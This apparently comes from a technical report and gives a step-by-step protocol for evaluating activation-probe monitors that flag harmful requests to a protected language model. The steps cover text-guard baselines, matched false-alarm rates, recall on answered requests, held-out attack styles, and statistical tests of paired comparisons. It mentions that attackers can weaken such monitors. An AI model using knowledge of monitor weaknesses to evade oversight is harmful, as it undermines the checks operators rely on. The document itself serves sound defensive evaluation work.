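An operator can run a fair test with the protected model, a set of harmful requests and a large pool of harmless ones. Attackers can weaken activation monitors, so good results on a fixed set of requests don't show how well a monitor will withstand attack.

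1. **Find out what the model answers.** Send every request to the protected model several times with the system prompt and settings used in the product. Judge the full replies, since a search for refusal phrases can count refusals as answers. Record the results for harmless requests too.

2. **Train text baselines on the same examples.** Include a word-count classifier, a sentence-embedding classifier and the best text guard that the operator could afford. If the probe's training set includes new examples, fine-tune the guard on them as well. Otherwise the test may credit the probe with an improvement that came from better data.

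3. **Match the false-alarm rates.** Set every monitor's threshold on the same harmless prompts, and hold combinations to the same total rate as single monitors. For a cascade, also compare the share of traffic that the first stage escalates.

4. **Measure recall on answered requests.** Report it separately from recall on refused requests, and count false alarms on harmless requests that the model would have answered. If the monitor reads the reply, also record how much harmful text the user would have seen before the flag.

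5. **Use requests unlike the training data.** Keep whole sources and types of attack out of training, rather than a random share of each. Include indirect, persuasive and blunt versions of both harmful and harmless requests, so that a monitor can't succeed by learning the style. Have people check that the rewording hasn't changed the aim.

6. **Test the system with and without the probe.** Keep the model, text guard and total false-positive rate the same, and count the harmful answers that each version lets through.

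The test needs enough answered requests to give a useful estimate. With 340, a recall of 21% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With only 12, as in Karne's blunt wording, one request changes recall by more than 8 points. If a model rarely answers the requests in a benchmark, the operator needs harder requests rather than more requests of the same kind.

Step 6 should compare the guard alone with the guard and probe together, request by request. Suppose the model answers 200 harmful requests, the text guard catches 110 of them, and the guard and probe together catch 124 at the same false-positive rate. The combination might catch 20 requests that the guard missed and lose 6 that it had caught, because adding the probe without raising the false-positive rate requires a stricter threshold for the guard. If the probe made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as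 20 to 6 would occur less than 1% of the time. A split of 57 to 43 would give the same net gain of 14 but could easily occur by chance.
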